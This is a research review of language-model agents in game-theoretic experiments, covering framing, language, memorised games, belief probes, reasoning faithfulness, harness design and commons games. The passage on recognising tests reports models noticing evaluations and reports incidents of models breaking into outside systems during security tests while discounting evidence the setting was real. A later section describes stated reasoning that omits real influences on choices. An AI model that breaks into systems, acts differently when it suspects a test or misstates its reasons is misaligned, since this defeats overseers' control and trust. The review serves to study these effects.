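Describing outcomes as losses can affect a model's choices even when it understands the outcomes. *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026) gave single agents a choice between a safe option and a gamble, worded in terms of lives saved or lives lost. The wording shifted two models' choices by 28 to 66 points, even when they could read more about the options. The researchers tested only models that answer directly, and they cite Ge and colleagues' finding that reasoning models are largely insensitive to this wording.

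### Cover stories

The largest effect of a cover story comes from old models. In a 2024 study, Lorè and Heydari described the same games as a business meeting or as a conversation between friends. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues took the cooperation rates from that study's charts. In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-4 cooperated in none of 300 business meetings and in about 99% of the conversations between friends. GPT-3.5 cooperated in 9% of the business meetings and 32% of the conversations.

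Later results are more mixed. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) reports on a public goods game that the researchers retold as a community project. Llama 3.3 70B contributed 94% of its tokens with or without the story. With the story, the share of free riders among o1-mini agents fell from 69.3% to 45.7%. The researchers conclude that the story didn't significantly alter the core behaviour, which fits the Llama result but understates the change in o1-mini.

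Removing the story can make play more selfish. In *GT-HarmBench* (2026), models given 490 prisoner's dilemmas with payoffs but no context defected 91% of the time on average. Adding numerical payoffs to realistic scenarios also made play more self-interested. However, adding payoffs changes more than the wording, because without numbers the model has to guess the payoffs.

A single sentence in the prompt can change how a model plays. *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action* (2026) examines prompts that suggest a default amount to take from a shared resource or to contribute to a group. The suggestion moved models towards the default even though it changed no payoff. Wording it as a permission weakened this effect in both games, while wording it as an instruction strengthened it only in the resource game. The same model could put high probability on the default under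 one wording and almost none under a trivial rephrasing. A claim that a model "follows defaults" therefore needs to include the sentence used to suggest the default.

A story can also reverse the effect of another part of the prompt. In the cheap-talk study, messages made play steadier in most comparisons but less steady in five, all in stories about friends or teammates. A researcher who used only the friendship story might have reached the opposite conclusion for some models.

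### Language

A faithful translation of a prompt describes the same game. In Han's experiment, the effect of payoff size varied between languages by a factor of about two within every model, and it was largest in English for four of the five models. But the translations weren't equivalent, because the Arabic and Chinese prompts listed penalties and then told the agent to maximise its reward. Han and colleagues kept this error so that their prompts would match earlier work. They therefore treat the languages as five different prompts and draw no conclusions about culture.

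Huynh and colleagues found that models playing a public goods game contributed more in English than in Vietnamese, by up to 29 points with cooperative personas. They suggest that English prompts may evoke norms of fairness more strongly. They also trained a program to match game logs in five languages to four standard strategies, and they attribute the differences between languages to cultural values in the training data.

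Their results are inconsistent, however. In the main text, Arabic and Vietnamese have the most constant defection, but in the appendix English does, and Vietnamese has the most unconditional cooperation. The strategy labels are also doubtful. In Han's larger study, which used a similar method, 94.6% of the tit-for-tat labels went to games that no standard strategy matched exactly. There is good evidence that changing the language changes play, but little reason yet to attribute this to culture rather than translation.

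### Remembered answers to famous games

A model may play a famous game from memory instead of using the payoffs in the prompt. Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Competing Large Language Models in Multi-Agent Gaming Environments*, raise this concern about fixed versions of classic games and let researchers vary the parameters. Changing the parameters helps most when it makes the remembered answer wrong.

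Bin Tareaf did this with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a split of 100 points and the other accepts or rejects it. Normally a rejection leaves both with nothing, so the responder gains by accepting any positive offer, although people often reject offers below about a third. In the altered version, the responder got 40 points for rejecting, so it should have refused any offer below 40. When most models played both roles, they never proposed the offers between 30 and 40 that would distinguish a remembered threshold from a calculated one, so the harness supplied a fixed range of offers.

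Only one of the twelve models, a small one trained to reason, set the correct threshold. Qwen3-32B rejected offers up to 30 but accepted 33 and 37, which gave it 7 and 3 points less than rejecting would have. It had shown no threshold in the ordinary game, and the one it adopted here was the threshold reported for humans in the literature. Qwen3-8B accepted every offer, including 10 points when it could have had 40 by rejecting. This is more a failure to respond to the game at all than memory of human behaviour, and an average rejection rate would not distinguish the two.

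A model can also follow a remembered pattern in only part of a game. Bin Tareaf changed the repeated prisoner's dilemma so that cooperating earned more in every round, whatever the other player did. Qwen3-32B cooperated in all of the first nine rounds, then defected in 32% of the final rounds. Defecting in the last round makes sense in the standard game, but in this version it lowered the model's score.

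Asking a model whether it recognises the game is a poor substitute for these tests. In Bin Tareaf's study, whether a model could name a game from its instructions did not predict any of the behaviour. But putting the name in the prompt can change behaviour a great deal. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) describes a test of gpt-oss-120B on a classic experiment in which the options are worded as gains or as losses. When the prompt did not name the experiment, the model nearly always chose the sure option under both wordings. When the prompt named it, the model chose the sure option 99.4% of the time for gains and 37.5% for losses, which is roughly the textbook pattern.

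The gap was even wider, at 79 points, for invented scenarios outside medicine, so the model wasn't just repeating the famous experiment's numbers. It may have learned how people are supposed to behave in such experiments and acted accordingly. That would be a serious problem when using named games to measure a model's own preferences.

### Recognising a test or a simulation

A model may still recognise a disguised game as a test, because a prompt about two agents, one pond and a running score contains many clues. OpenAI's November 2026 system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which Mowshowitz quotes, describes increased signs that the model recognised evaluations.

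The model would be right, since there is no pond. But this is a problem if a researcher uses the log to predict what the model would do with real fish. The model might overfish in the game because nothing is at stake, or hold back because it expects the researchers to approve. Huynh and colleagues' message template includes the instruction to "Speak as if this were a real economic decision with real consequences", but a model can follow that instruction and still treat the decision as pretend.

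Models can also mistake a real environment for a simulation. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of incidents in which its models broke into outside systems during security tests. The prompts had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic found that the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. The incidents had no control group, so they don't show how much the statement in the prompt contributed, but they suggest that researchers should treat "this is a simulation" as part of the experimental condition.

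Researchers could present the pond game both as a labelled experiment and as a realistic task, such as two purchasing agents drawing on a supplier's limited stock. If play differs, they shouldn't assume that the result from the labelled version applies to the task. If play is the same, the model may have recognised the realistic version as an experiment too.

### When the framing is the subject

A good reply is that people don't pass these tests either. Liberman, Samuels and Ross found that people cooperated at different rates in the same prisoner's dilemma depending on whether its name suggested a community or a market, but few would conclude that human cooperation is an illusion. Real situations come with names and relationships, and a researcher may want to know how a model treats a friend compared with a competitor.

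A story can also contain information that a sensible player should use. In a stag hunt, a player who hears that the other is a friend has a reason to expect cooperation, and the best response to cooperation is to cooperate. But in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, defection gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does, so GPT-4's jump from 0% to 99% cooperation can't be a best response to a friendlier co-player. The story must have changed the model's objective or led it to stop using the payoffs.

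It covers listing order and payoff units even less, since moving an option from the first line to the second doesn't test trust. A study of friendship should therefore vary the friendship deliberately, use several stories of each kind, and rotate the letters and the order of the options within each story. Its conclusion would then be about how the model plays with friends in those stories, which is narrower than a general cooperation rate but much more likely to hold up.

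## From beliefs about the game to actions

In a partly observed game, an agent has to infer what it can't see, such as another player's cards or strategy, and then choose an action that suits what it inferred. The log records only the action, so a bad move could result from an error in either step.

Suppose the pond is low and agent A's co-player is a fixed program that either always takes small catches (the patient program) or always takes big ones (the greedy program). A doesn't know which. Against the patient program, a small catch refills the pond and is worth 18.6 to A, compared with 17.8 for a big one. Against the greedy program the pond can't refill, so a big catch is worth 10 and a small one 9. The co-player's next catch will reveal which program it is, but A has to choose first. A should take the small catch if it thinks the probability that it faces the patient program is above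 about 54%.

Suppose the program is patient and A takes a big catch. A might have put the chance of a patient co-player at 30% and responded correctly to that belief, or put it at 90% and then chosen badly. A clearer record of the co-player's past could fix the first problem but not the second. A small catch is just as ambiguous, since an agent that takes small catches by habit would also get this case right.

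### Reading beliefs from a model's activity

Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, tried to separate the two steps by looking inside three open-weight models, Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B. They used three games:

- **Repeated matrix games:** two players each choose A or B, and the opponent plays A with a fixed probability that the model has to work out from past rounds.
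- **Generalized Kuhn poker:** three players each hold one card from a deck of 20 and bet for up to three rounds.
- **The Chameleon:** four players each give a one-word clue to a secret word, but one of them, the chameleon, doesn't know the word and has to bluff.

When a model processes a prompt, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers. A linear probe is a weighted sum of these numbers. Researchers fit the weights on games where they know the hidden fact, then test the probe on new games. Sobotka and colleagues applied their probes at the last token of the prompt, just before the model chose its action. They also asked each model in words about the same hidden fact.

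The probes were more accurate than the models' own statements in four of five tests. The exception was the secret word in The Chameleon, where the researchers couldn't use an ordinary trained probe and used a cruder method instead. The probes also picked up more than what was in the prompt. A linear formula fitted directly to the payoffs and past moves did nearly as well as the probes at estimating the opponent's action probabilities, which are close to a simple count. But it did no better than chance at finding the game's equilibrium or telling which of two types the opponent was, so the models must have done some of that computation themselves.

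Accuracy fell when the inference took more steps. In one-step problems, the prompt gave the strategies of two possible opponent types, and for the larger models the probes classified the type correctly more than 75% of the time. When each type had one strategy for red rounds and another for blue rounds, accuracy dropped below 65%. Accuracy was no higher when the model had to derive each type's strategy from its payoffs.

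The models' play followed a different pattern. In a version where every prompt included the payoffs, Llama chose the best response 94% of the time in the hardest condition, more often than in the easiest. It may have responded directly to the opponent's past moves without working out the opponent's type, so a good move is weak evidence of a correct belief.

The researchers also tested how easily a probe could recover each of the opponent's past moves from Llama's activity in round 15. The first and latest moves were the easiest to recover, and the probe needed the most training for those in the middle. The researchers suggest that an opponent could exploit this by cooperating early, cheating in the middle and cooperating again at the end. This strategy is worth testing, but a move that is hard for a probe to recover may still affect the model's choice.

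### Updating a belief

Bayes' rule says how much each new move should change a belief. Suppose the opponent is one of two types, and that b₁ and b₂ are the probabilities the model gives them before it sees action a. If the types play a with probabilities π₁(a) and π₂(a), the new probabilities b₁′ and b₂′ should satisfy

log(b₁′ / b₂′) = log(b₁ / b₂) + log(π₁(a) / π₂(a)).

One of the study's prompts describes one type of opponent that plays A 28% of the time and another that plays A 63% of the time. If the two types start out equally likely and the opponent plays A, the log odds of the 28% type change by log(0.28 / 0.63) = −0.81, and its probability falls from 50% to 31%. If the opponent then plays B, the log odds change by log(0.72 / 0.37) = 0.67, and the probability rises to 46%.

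Sobotka and colleagues compared the actual change in belief after each move with the change this formula requires. In the early rounds of the matrix games, the two were closely correlated and similar in size. For beliefs read by the probes, the correlation had fallen below half its initial value by round 10 in the matrix games and by the third turn in the other two games. The changes also became too small. For example, a model that made only half the required update after that first A would lower the probability to 40% instead of 31%.

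Noise in the probe could explain part of the falling correlation, because each change is the difference between two imperfect readings. But noise alone wouldn't make the changes systematically too small, and the models' verbal beliefs, which involve no probe, drifted too. The verbal beliefs of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, two models that could reason before answering, also drifted, but more slowly.

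### Good beliefs and poor actions

In the matrix games, the researchers calculated the best response to each belief that the probe had decoded and compared its expected payoff with that of the model's own play. The best response would have had a higher expected payoff in about 95% of games. Llama's own play covered only 34.4% of the distance from random choice to the best possible play. Best responses to its decoded beliefs would have covered about 97.5%, closing 96.2% of the gap between its own play and the best possible play.

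Part of the problem was that Llama preferred the letter A. It often gave the best response a probability above 0.9 when that response was A, but a much lower and widely varying probability when it was B. The preference remained when B was listed first, so it was for the letter itself, whereas Foster found a habit of choosing the first-listed action.

These models had to answer with a single letter, and the gap is smaller in newer models. For GPT-5.4 mini, the best response to its own stated belief would have earned a higher payoff in 8.5% of two-action games and 28.1% of three-action games. Reasoning before the answer mostly removed the letter preference in GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The 95% figure is thus a poor guide to how a current leading model plays when it can reason before answering, but it shows how poorly a model's actions can reflect the information available to it.

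Putting a model's decoded belief in its prompt changed its play a great deal but didn't consistently raise its payoffs. A harness that only gives an agent a prediction of its opponent's play may therefore do little to raise the agent's payoffs.

### Information that is present but unused

A successful probe shows that a simple formula can recover the hidden fact from the model's activity, but not that the fact influences the action. To test whether it does, Sobotka and colleagues pushed the activity in the direction the probe had found, to mimic an opponent with a different strategy or a higher card. In about 70% of trials in the matrix games, this moved the model's action probabilities towards what they would have been if the change were real, compared with 50% expected by chance. For gpt-oss in poker, the figure was close to chance.

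So the decoded belief has only a weak influence on the model's choice. The model may represent the opponent accurately but use that information badly, or its choice may depend on a broader pattern of activity that the probe only partly captures. The payoff comparison holds in both cases because it changes nothing inside the model.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists three explanations for gaps of this kind: the model lacks the ability, has it but doesn't use it unprompted, or forms the right representation without connecting it to its choice. To decide between them, it proposes altering a represented belief while the model plays a game such as Hanabi, where players must reason about one another without being told to. Shifting the model's activations along a probe's direction is a first attempt at this.

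*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes similar tests on gpt-oss-20b, which had to collect a key and reach a goal on a grid. The researchers could predict from the model's activity how settled its choice was, but pushing that activity towards a particular move produced it in only 3.6% of cases, the same as a random push. Replacing all the activity over the last 12 tokens of reasoning with activity from another decision worked in 20.8% of cases at best.

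Editing the written reasoning had far more effect. When Okcu and colleagues gave the model reasoning copied from a different decision, it gave a probability of 60–67% to the move that went with the copied text and only 13–17% to the move it had originally chosen. Adding one sentence in favour of the model's second choice usually made that its first choice, even when the original first choice had a probability above 95%. Adding a neutral sentence did so less than 10% of the time.

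### Stated reasons as evidence

Researchers often quote a model's reasoning to explain its strategy. The editing results give this practice some support, since the text affects the action, but text can affect an action without giving the real reason for it. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) sets a stricter standard. The reasoning must determine the answer and include everything in the prompt that affects the answer, and changing the reasoning must affect the answer.

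Models' explanations often leave out something that influenced their choices. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews experiments, including some from 2025, in which researchers put a hint in the prompt and the model frequently followed it without mentioning it. In a game, the order in which the prompt lists the actions could also influence the model without being mentioned. A model that favours the first-listed catch might cite sustainability when the small catch is first and self-defence when the big catch is first, and either explanation would look like a strategy.

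Other 2025 work in the same review found that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do the task. This suggests that a model's explanation is more trustworthy when it has had to estimate an opponent's habits from 30 rounds of play than when it is choosing in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. The evidence is too mixed to support much more than this. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes faithfulness as depending on the model, the task and the structure of the reasoning, and summaries of early work differ on whether larger models are more or less faithful.

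Okcu and colleagues interrupted the model at many points in its reasoning and made it choose a move. The move it chose typically stopped changing about halfway through. When the text contained an explicit decision, the choice had nearly always settled earlier, by a median of 523 tokens. The cause of a decision is therefore unlikely to be found in the sentence that states it.

Poker allows a more detailed test because a program can check each step of the argument. Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, first checked whether models carry out the decisions they state. When a parser searched the free text for phrases such as "should raise", Claude Haiku 4.5 seemed to contradict itself in 26.4% of decisions. When the model had to put its decision on a labelled line, the figure fell to 0.7%. Most of the apparent contradictions arose because the parser misread sentences in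 which the model considered several moves.

That casts doubt on some earlier evidence. Dai, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?*, report a "knowing–doing gap" in which models reason well and then act differently. Some cases are clear, such as a small Qwen model that concluded it should fold and then raised. But the measured gap is based on 20 pieces of reasoning per model, which GPT-4.1 mini scored from 0 to 2. In one of the two games, o4-mini averaged 1.85, losing three of 40 possible points.

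Wang found a larger problem one step earlier, between the reasons and the decision. Haiku had to state its chance of winning, the share of the pot it would have to pay to stay in, the rule it was applying and its decision. In one hand, it put its chance of winning at 42% and the share at 16.7%, and gave a rule to raise if the chance was more than five points above the share. It then decided to call, citing the hand's "marginal strength". Mistakes of this kind made up a third of the errors Wang could classify. Another 38% came from bad estimates of the chance of winning, and the rest were borderline cases.

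Of the 218 decisions that broke the stated rule, 217 were more cautious than the rule required. Wang attributes this to hedging, and telling the model to apply the rule mechanically did cut such decisions from 13.9% to 6.8%. This pattern is partly unavoidable, since a player whose rule calls for a raise can break it only by being more cautious. The rule is also crude, and a good player might sensibly ignore it. But someone who took the rule as Haiku's strategy would predict more raises than Haiku makes. The same mistake accounted for only 8% of DeepSeek-Reasoner's errors, so the size of the problem depends on the model.

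A model's stated reason is best treated as a hypothesis to test. If a model at the pond writes "B broke its promise, so I'll take the big catch", a researcher can remove the broken promise from the record and send the model each version 40 times. If big catches are just as common without the broken promise, it wasn't the reason. *Position* (2026), which argues for training models to be more self-consistent, describes a general form of this test. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) lists simpler checks, such as asking for the answer without reasoning, inserting a mistake into the reasoning or replacing it with meaningless filler. If the action stays the same in all of these checks, the reasoning probably wasn't needed.

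### Letting code choose the action

If models infer better than they act, a harness can have the model do the inference and leave the choice of action to code. Kang (2026) studies such a method in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*. At each step, the model reads the history and picks, from a fixed menu, the strategy the opponent seems to be using. Code then simulates each of the agent's own candidate strategies against that strategy and follows the one that earns the most.

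Acting on a single guess can give a lower payoff than the best response to the whole belief. If the model gives the strategies on the menu probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, and payoffs are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the difference is at most 1 − (p₁² + p₂² + …). This limit is 0.18 for probabilities of 90% and 10%, and about 0.02 for 99% and 1%.

Kang proves that if all players use this method, then with probability 1 there comes a point after which their play always stays close to that of an approximate Nash equilibrium of the remaining game. The proof needs several assumptions:

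- The game repeats forever with discounting, and everyone sees every action. The main theorem also assumes known payoffs, while a second version lets agents learn their own from noisy rewards.
- The game is outside a class that includes rock-paper-scissors, where equilibrium requires random play.
- Each agent updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule and never gives zero probability to something that can happen.
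- The menu is finite and contains the opponent's true strategy, and play eventually rules out every alternative that would change what the agent's own plans are worth.
- Each agent carries out the plan that the code selects.

The assumption about the menu is hard to meet, because the opponent also adapts and the menu has to include its whole way of adapting. Kang cites research suggesting that language models approximate Bayesian learning, but Sobotka and colleagues found that models moved away from it as games went on. The theorem also covers only repeated games, in which the situation never changes, so it doesn't apply directly to the pond.

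Kang tested the method with two copies of Qwen 3.5-27B in five games, including the prisoner's dilemma and a game about price promotions. Each game ran 20 times for at least 200 rounds. Kang compared the method with the same model with its reasoning switched off, and with a version that predicted the opponent's next move before choosing, as in the study by Akata and colleagues. The table shows how often play in rounds 190 to 200 matched any equilibrium, and how often it matched one particular cooperative pattern, each as a range across the five games.

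| Method | Any equilibrium, known payoffs | Cooperative pattern, known payoffs | Any equilibrium, hidden payoffs | Cooperative pattern, hidden payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 0–100% | 0% | 69–100% | 0–10% |
| Predict, then act | 100% | 0% | 60–100% | 0–15% |
| Infer strategy, then compute | 100% | 99.5–100% | 90.5–100% | 73–79% |

Matching some equilibrium was easy, since constant defection in the prisoner's dilemma is one. The cooperative pattern is the real test, and only the method that used code did well on it. But in those runs, the prompts described the pattern and told each agent to expect the other to follow it, so the model had little left to infer, and code did the planning. This is good evidence for the harness design but much weaker evidence for Kang's broader claim that ordinary models reach stable play through their own reasoning. A fairer comparison would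 have given the same model room to reason about the long run but no simulator.

Poker researchers have moved even more of the work outside the model. Dai and colleagues trained a model to call a solver, a program that computes near-equilibrium play, and the model then explains the move the solver returns. Because the solver chose the move, the explanation can't reveal the model's strategy, even if it is excellent poker analysis. *PokerSkill* (2026) uses no solver and instead gives the model a structured analysis of each situation.

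At the pond, acting on a single guess about the other player's strategy could lower A's return. A run of small catches from a full pond fits both "always small" and a strategy that answers any big catch with big catches forever. If the model's guess is "always small", the code takes a big catch. That plan is worth 20.69 if the guess is right and 12.9 if it is wrong, while continuing to take small catches is worth 20 in both cases. At even odds, the big catch is worth at most 16.8 on average, so A should keep taking small catches. But an agent that draws a new guess at every step will sooner or later draw "always small" and could start a punishment that never ends. The two players would then be in equilibrium, and each would earn 1 per step instead of 2.

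A safer harness would ask the model for the probability of each strategy on the menu and have the code compute the best response to the whole distribution. The log would then contain the belief as well as the action. If A took a big catch against a patient co-player, a researcher could check whether the model gave the wrong probabilities or the code miscalculated.

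## What results from groups of models show about the players

A group's earnings, and whether its shared resource lasts, depend on the policies of all its members. At the pond, an agent that always takes small catches earns 20 beside a co-player that does the same, but 3.64 beside one that always takes big catches. An episode in which copies of model X cooperated therefore doesn't show that model X cooperates in general. The model might take small catches with anyone, or only until another player takes a big one, or only because its prompt lists the small catch first.

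*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, the first simulation of a shared resource for language-model agents. In one of its three scenarios, five agents fish a lake that holds up to 100 tons. Each month they choose their catches privately, learn what everyone took, and then talk. The remaining fish double, up to 100 tons, but if less than 5 tons remain, the lake collapses permanently. Starting from a full lake, each agent can take 10 tons a month indefinitely. A run survives if the lake lasts 12 months.

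Each run used five copies of one model. GPT-4o did best of the fifteen models, surviving in 8 of its 15 runs, and most models never survived. These models are long out of date, but the example still shows that a survival rate is a score for a whole group. Suppose four agents take 10 tons every month and the fifth takes 30. After the first month, 30 of the lake's 100 tons of fish are left, and they grow to 60. In the second month the agents try to take 70 tons, which empties the lake. The run counts as a failure for the model, although four of its five copies never took more than 10 tons a month.

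Piatti and colleagues also had four GPT-4o agents play for three months before adding a fifth, whose prompt told it to maximise its own profit. Survival fell from 8 of 15 runs to 5. This is weak evidence, since chance alone would produce a gap at least this large nearly half the time. But the newcomer was also GPT-4o, so the same model played both the established community and the agent that threatened it.

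### Eight models among their own copies

Guo and colleagues had eight recent models play the two OpenSocialJax games, in which a harness logs facts for each agent and the agents write their own notes. In the main experiment, each team was five copies of one model. Each model played three episodes of each game, with five trials per episode.

| Model | First apple in OpenCleanup, trial 1 | First apple, later trials | Team's cleaning after trial 2 | OpenHarvest points per agent | Points per apple |
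|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | step 157 | step 47 | slightly down | 13.5 | 0.84 |
| GPT-6 Sol | step 145 | step 74 | down | 10.2 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | step 209 | step 179 | down | 9.3 | 0.69 |
| GPT-6 Luna | step 142 | step 94 | down | 8.9 | 0.66 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | step 299 | step 188 | down | 8.9 | 0.62 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | step 237 | step 153 | slightly down | 8.6 | 0.63 |
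| Qwen3.5-4B | step 390 | step 257 | up | 8.4 | 0.61 |
| Gemma 4 31B | step 170 | step 75 | steady | 8.3 | 0.61 |

In OpenCleanup, almost every team earned more in the second trial than in the first, because the agents no longer had to work out which pairs of tools cleaned the river. For several models, the gain then faded. To measure how widely each team shared the cleaning, the researchers calculated its effective number of cleaners, 1 / (s₁² + … + s₅²), where each s is one agent's share of the waste cleared. The number is 5 if all five agents clean equally and 1 if one agent does everything. Shares of 40%, 30%, 20%, 10% and 0% give 3.3. The effective number of cleaners fell over the trials for every model except Qwen3.5-4B, which was still learning to use the tools.

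A falling number can result from free-riding or from a sensible division of labour, and the team's total cleaning helps to distinguish the two. The Claude and Gemma teams kept cleaning nearly as much, and their earnings held steady or rose, which fits a division of labour. Both GPT-6 teams and the Qwen3.8 and DeepSeek teams cleaned less and earned less, which fits free-riding.

Agents running the same model can behave very differently in the same trial. After the second trial of one episode, a GPT-6 Luna agent noted that it "ate 39 apples without firing or entering the river". Another Luna agent in that trial had cleared 49 cells and eaten nothing. The two had the same weights and instructions but different starting positions and experiences. It would therefore be wrong to conclude that Luna free-rides, and a description of its policy has to cover both agents' behavior.

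In OpenHarvest, no team kept its orchard alive for a full trial. Six of the eight models earned little more than a simple program that eats apples as fast as it can. Claude's agents earned the most, and their orchards lasted much longer than the others'. They ended up knowing about as many of the apples' hidden values as Sol's agents did (76% and 78%), but they took 72% of their apples at the most valuable stage, compared with 52% for Sol and 35–46% for the rest.

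Dividing the points by the points per apple suggests that each Claude agent ate about 16 apples per trial and each agent in the other teams about 14. So Claude's lead over the weaker teams came mostly from picking better apples, but about half of its lead over Sol came from eating more of them. A high score in this game therefore only partly measures restraint.

Claude's restraint also declined. Its orchards lasted longest in the second trial, and from the third trial on, nearly all its agents concluded that holding back wasn't worthwhile. One agent, whose rivals were copies of itself, wrote, "eat the good ones before rivals do".

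### The same models in a mixed team

Guo and colleagues then built mixed teams, in which Claude, Sol, DeepSeek, GLM and the larger Qwen model each controlled one agent. In OpenCleanup, Claude did a growing share of the cleaning, while DeepSeek and Qwen almost stopped. The mixed team collected more apples than any single-model team except Claude's. The agents that cleaned least gained the most, and Claude earned far less than it had when teamed with copies of itself.

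In OpenHarvest, Claude still picked apples at their best stage when it played in the mixed team, but it no longer left any to regrow, and its score fell to the level of the others. The team stripped the orchard as fast as the weaker models' own teams had. In one episode, Claude's agent noted that it had zapped the worst offender once or twice, without effect.

A single policy could explain why Claude looks generous in one game and selfish in the other. The researchers checked the incentives with Schelling diagrams, which plot what a cooperator and a defector earn for each number of cooperating co-players. GPT-6 Luna played all five agents, and a line in each prompt told the agent to care either about the group or only about its own score. In OpenHarvest, defectors earned more than cooperators regardless of what the others did. In OpenCleanup, an agent earned more by defecting if the other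 four cooperated, but more by cooperating if the other four defected, because no apples grow unless somebody cleans the river. A purely selfish agent might therefore clean the river when nobody else does, yet overharvest the orchard when others are doing the same.

The diagrams describe Luna under two prompts, so they don't settle what was best for Claude. They do show which comparison is missing from the claim that Claude lost earnings by cleaning. The finding that Claude earned less comes from comparing two teams with different co-players. Measuring what Claude lost by cleaning would require comparing its earnings in the mixed team with what it would have earned there if it had stopped, and the experiments didn't include a version in which it stopped.

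### What three seeds can support

Each seed supplies one map and one set of rules. Scores within an episode are not independent, because the five agents share a river and their play in trial 3 depends on notes from trial 2. The effective sample size for each model and game is therefore much closer to the three seeds than to the 15 trials or 75 individual scores.

Every team stripped its orchard in every trial, so the result is firm for these three maps. However, a model that failed on all three could still succeed on as many as 63% of maps in general, at the usual 95% confidence level. Because all eight models failed, a success rate that high is unlikely, but they all played on the same three maps, so an unusually harsh map would have hurt them all.

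Using the same maps makes comparisons between models fairer, but if two models are equally good, one will still beat the other on all three maps a quarter of the time. Claude's lead in OpenHarvest is large enough to take seriously, and its agents' notes fit the explanation. The order of the six models that scored between 8.3 and 9.3 points means very little. The mixed-team results show what can happen, but they come from only three episodes per game, each with a single Claude agent, which is too few to estimate well how often it happens.

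### Why copies are a special case

Copies of a model share weights, and usually a system prompt too, so they tend to have the same habits. Suppose a model takes the small catch 90% of the time under half of all possible wordings of the prompt and 10% of the time under the other half. Two copies that receive the same wording make the same choice 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), while a copy paired with a player whose habits are unrelated matches it only half the time. The two copies can therefore look well coordinated without either one predicting or responding to the other. In Bin Tareaf's naming game, for example, agents agreed on the first name in a shared list.

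Researchers who train small networks can avoid some of this by giving each agent its own parameters. Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained agents with and without shared parameters in *SocialJax*, an earlier set of games, and point out that separate parameters keep agents from settling into uniform conventions. Prompted copies of a model always share their parameters. A harness can vary their prompts, and their histories diverge as they play, as with the two Luna agents, but they may be identical at the first step.

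A shared prompt can also have the same effect as an agreement among the players. Piatti and colleagues added a sentence to the GovSim prompts explaining that the resource would shrink if everyone took more than a certain amount, and the groups sustained their resources significantly better. Every copy of the model received that sentence at once. In a real fishing fleet, no one can ensure that every captain considers the same point, and a captain who didn't could profit from the restraint of those who did.

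Different models can also share conventions. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) paired four models in every order in a game where two players want to match but prefer different options. In eleven of the twelve pairings that answered directly, the players settled mostly or entirely on the first player's favourite. Swapping the models between seats made no difference. Both players may have learned the same default from similar text.

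### Messages between copies

*Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, from September 2026, shows how oddly copies of a model can play against each other. Pairs of the same small open model played ten rounds of one of four games, under one of six cover stories. In half the pairs, each agent sent a one-sentence, non-binding message before every round. The experiment used four models and ran 100 pairs for each combination of model, game, cover story and message condition, for a total of 19,200 pairs.

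Without messages, agents switched actions between consecutive rounds 63.8% of the time. An agent that chooses at random with fixed probabilities switches at most half the time on average, so some agents were following a more regular pattern. Qwen 2.5 7B and Granite 3.3 8B accounted for most of this pattern, switching in more than 90% of cases. In the game Harmony, where A is the better choice whatever the other player does, both agents alternated perfectly in 591 of 600 Qwen pairs. In 73% of those pairs, they alternated in step, both choosing A and then both choosing B. This earned them 2.5 points per round, while always choosing A would have earned them 5.

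The agents did not need to coordinate to move in step. If two agents alternate without regard to each other, and both favor the same opening action, each choosing it about 84% of the time, they will be in step 73% of the time. A researcher who saw only the matching moves might have thought the agents had reached an agreement.

Messages cut the switching rate to 18.9%. Play became steadier in 71 of the 96 combinations of model, game and story, and less steady in five. Average payoffs rose in all four games, for example from 2.34 to 2.74 points per round in the prisoner's dilemma and from 3.40 to 4.43 in Harmony. The effect varied widely between models. Switching fell by 83 percentage points for Qwen and 74 for Granite, but only 15 for Gemma 2 9B and 8 for Falcon 3 7B.

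A follow-up makes it doubtful that the agents made promises and believed them. The researchers replayed recorded games and changed only the latest message. For Qwen, the co-player's real message lowered the expected switching rate by 12.9 points compared with no message. Unrelated statements such as "The sky is blue" lowered it by 7.4 points, but raised it by 8.2 when the prompt presented them as coming from the co-player. For Granite, the latest message made almost no difference, so its much steadier play must have come from earlier messages, its own messages or the altered history. Because every pair consisted of copies of the same model, the experiment can't show whether messages would help either model play with a partner that isn't a copy of itself.

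### Unfamiliar co-players

Cooperation among copies of a model often doesn't carry over to games with other models. In the prisoner's dilemma of the circuit study, the three larger models always cooperated with themselves and with each other, but every pairing with an 8-billion-parameter model that defected ended in mutual defection. In Affonso's comparison of 16 models, most cooperated with their own copies about as often as with other models, or more often, so the rate among copies is best read as an upper limit on the rate with other models.

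In competitive games, a model's results against other models can also differ widely from its results against its own copies. Werewolf is a game of hidden roles in which a few players secretly work against the rest. According to *SocialGym* (2026), GPT-5-mini won 89% of its games as the werewolves against other models but only 37% against its own copies. The second figure depends on how well GPT-5-mini plays both werewolves and villagers, and on how the game is balanced.

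The Concordia contest, which Smith and colleagues reported in December 2025, tested agents with co-players that the agents' designers had never seen. It attracted 197 participants, and 25 teams submitted final agents. Every agent had to use the same small model, Gemma 2 9B, so the teams competed on the code that handled its memory, prompts and calculations. The five settings included haggling over fruit, organising a strike and choosing a pub with friends.

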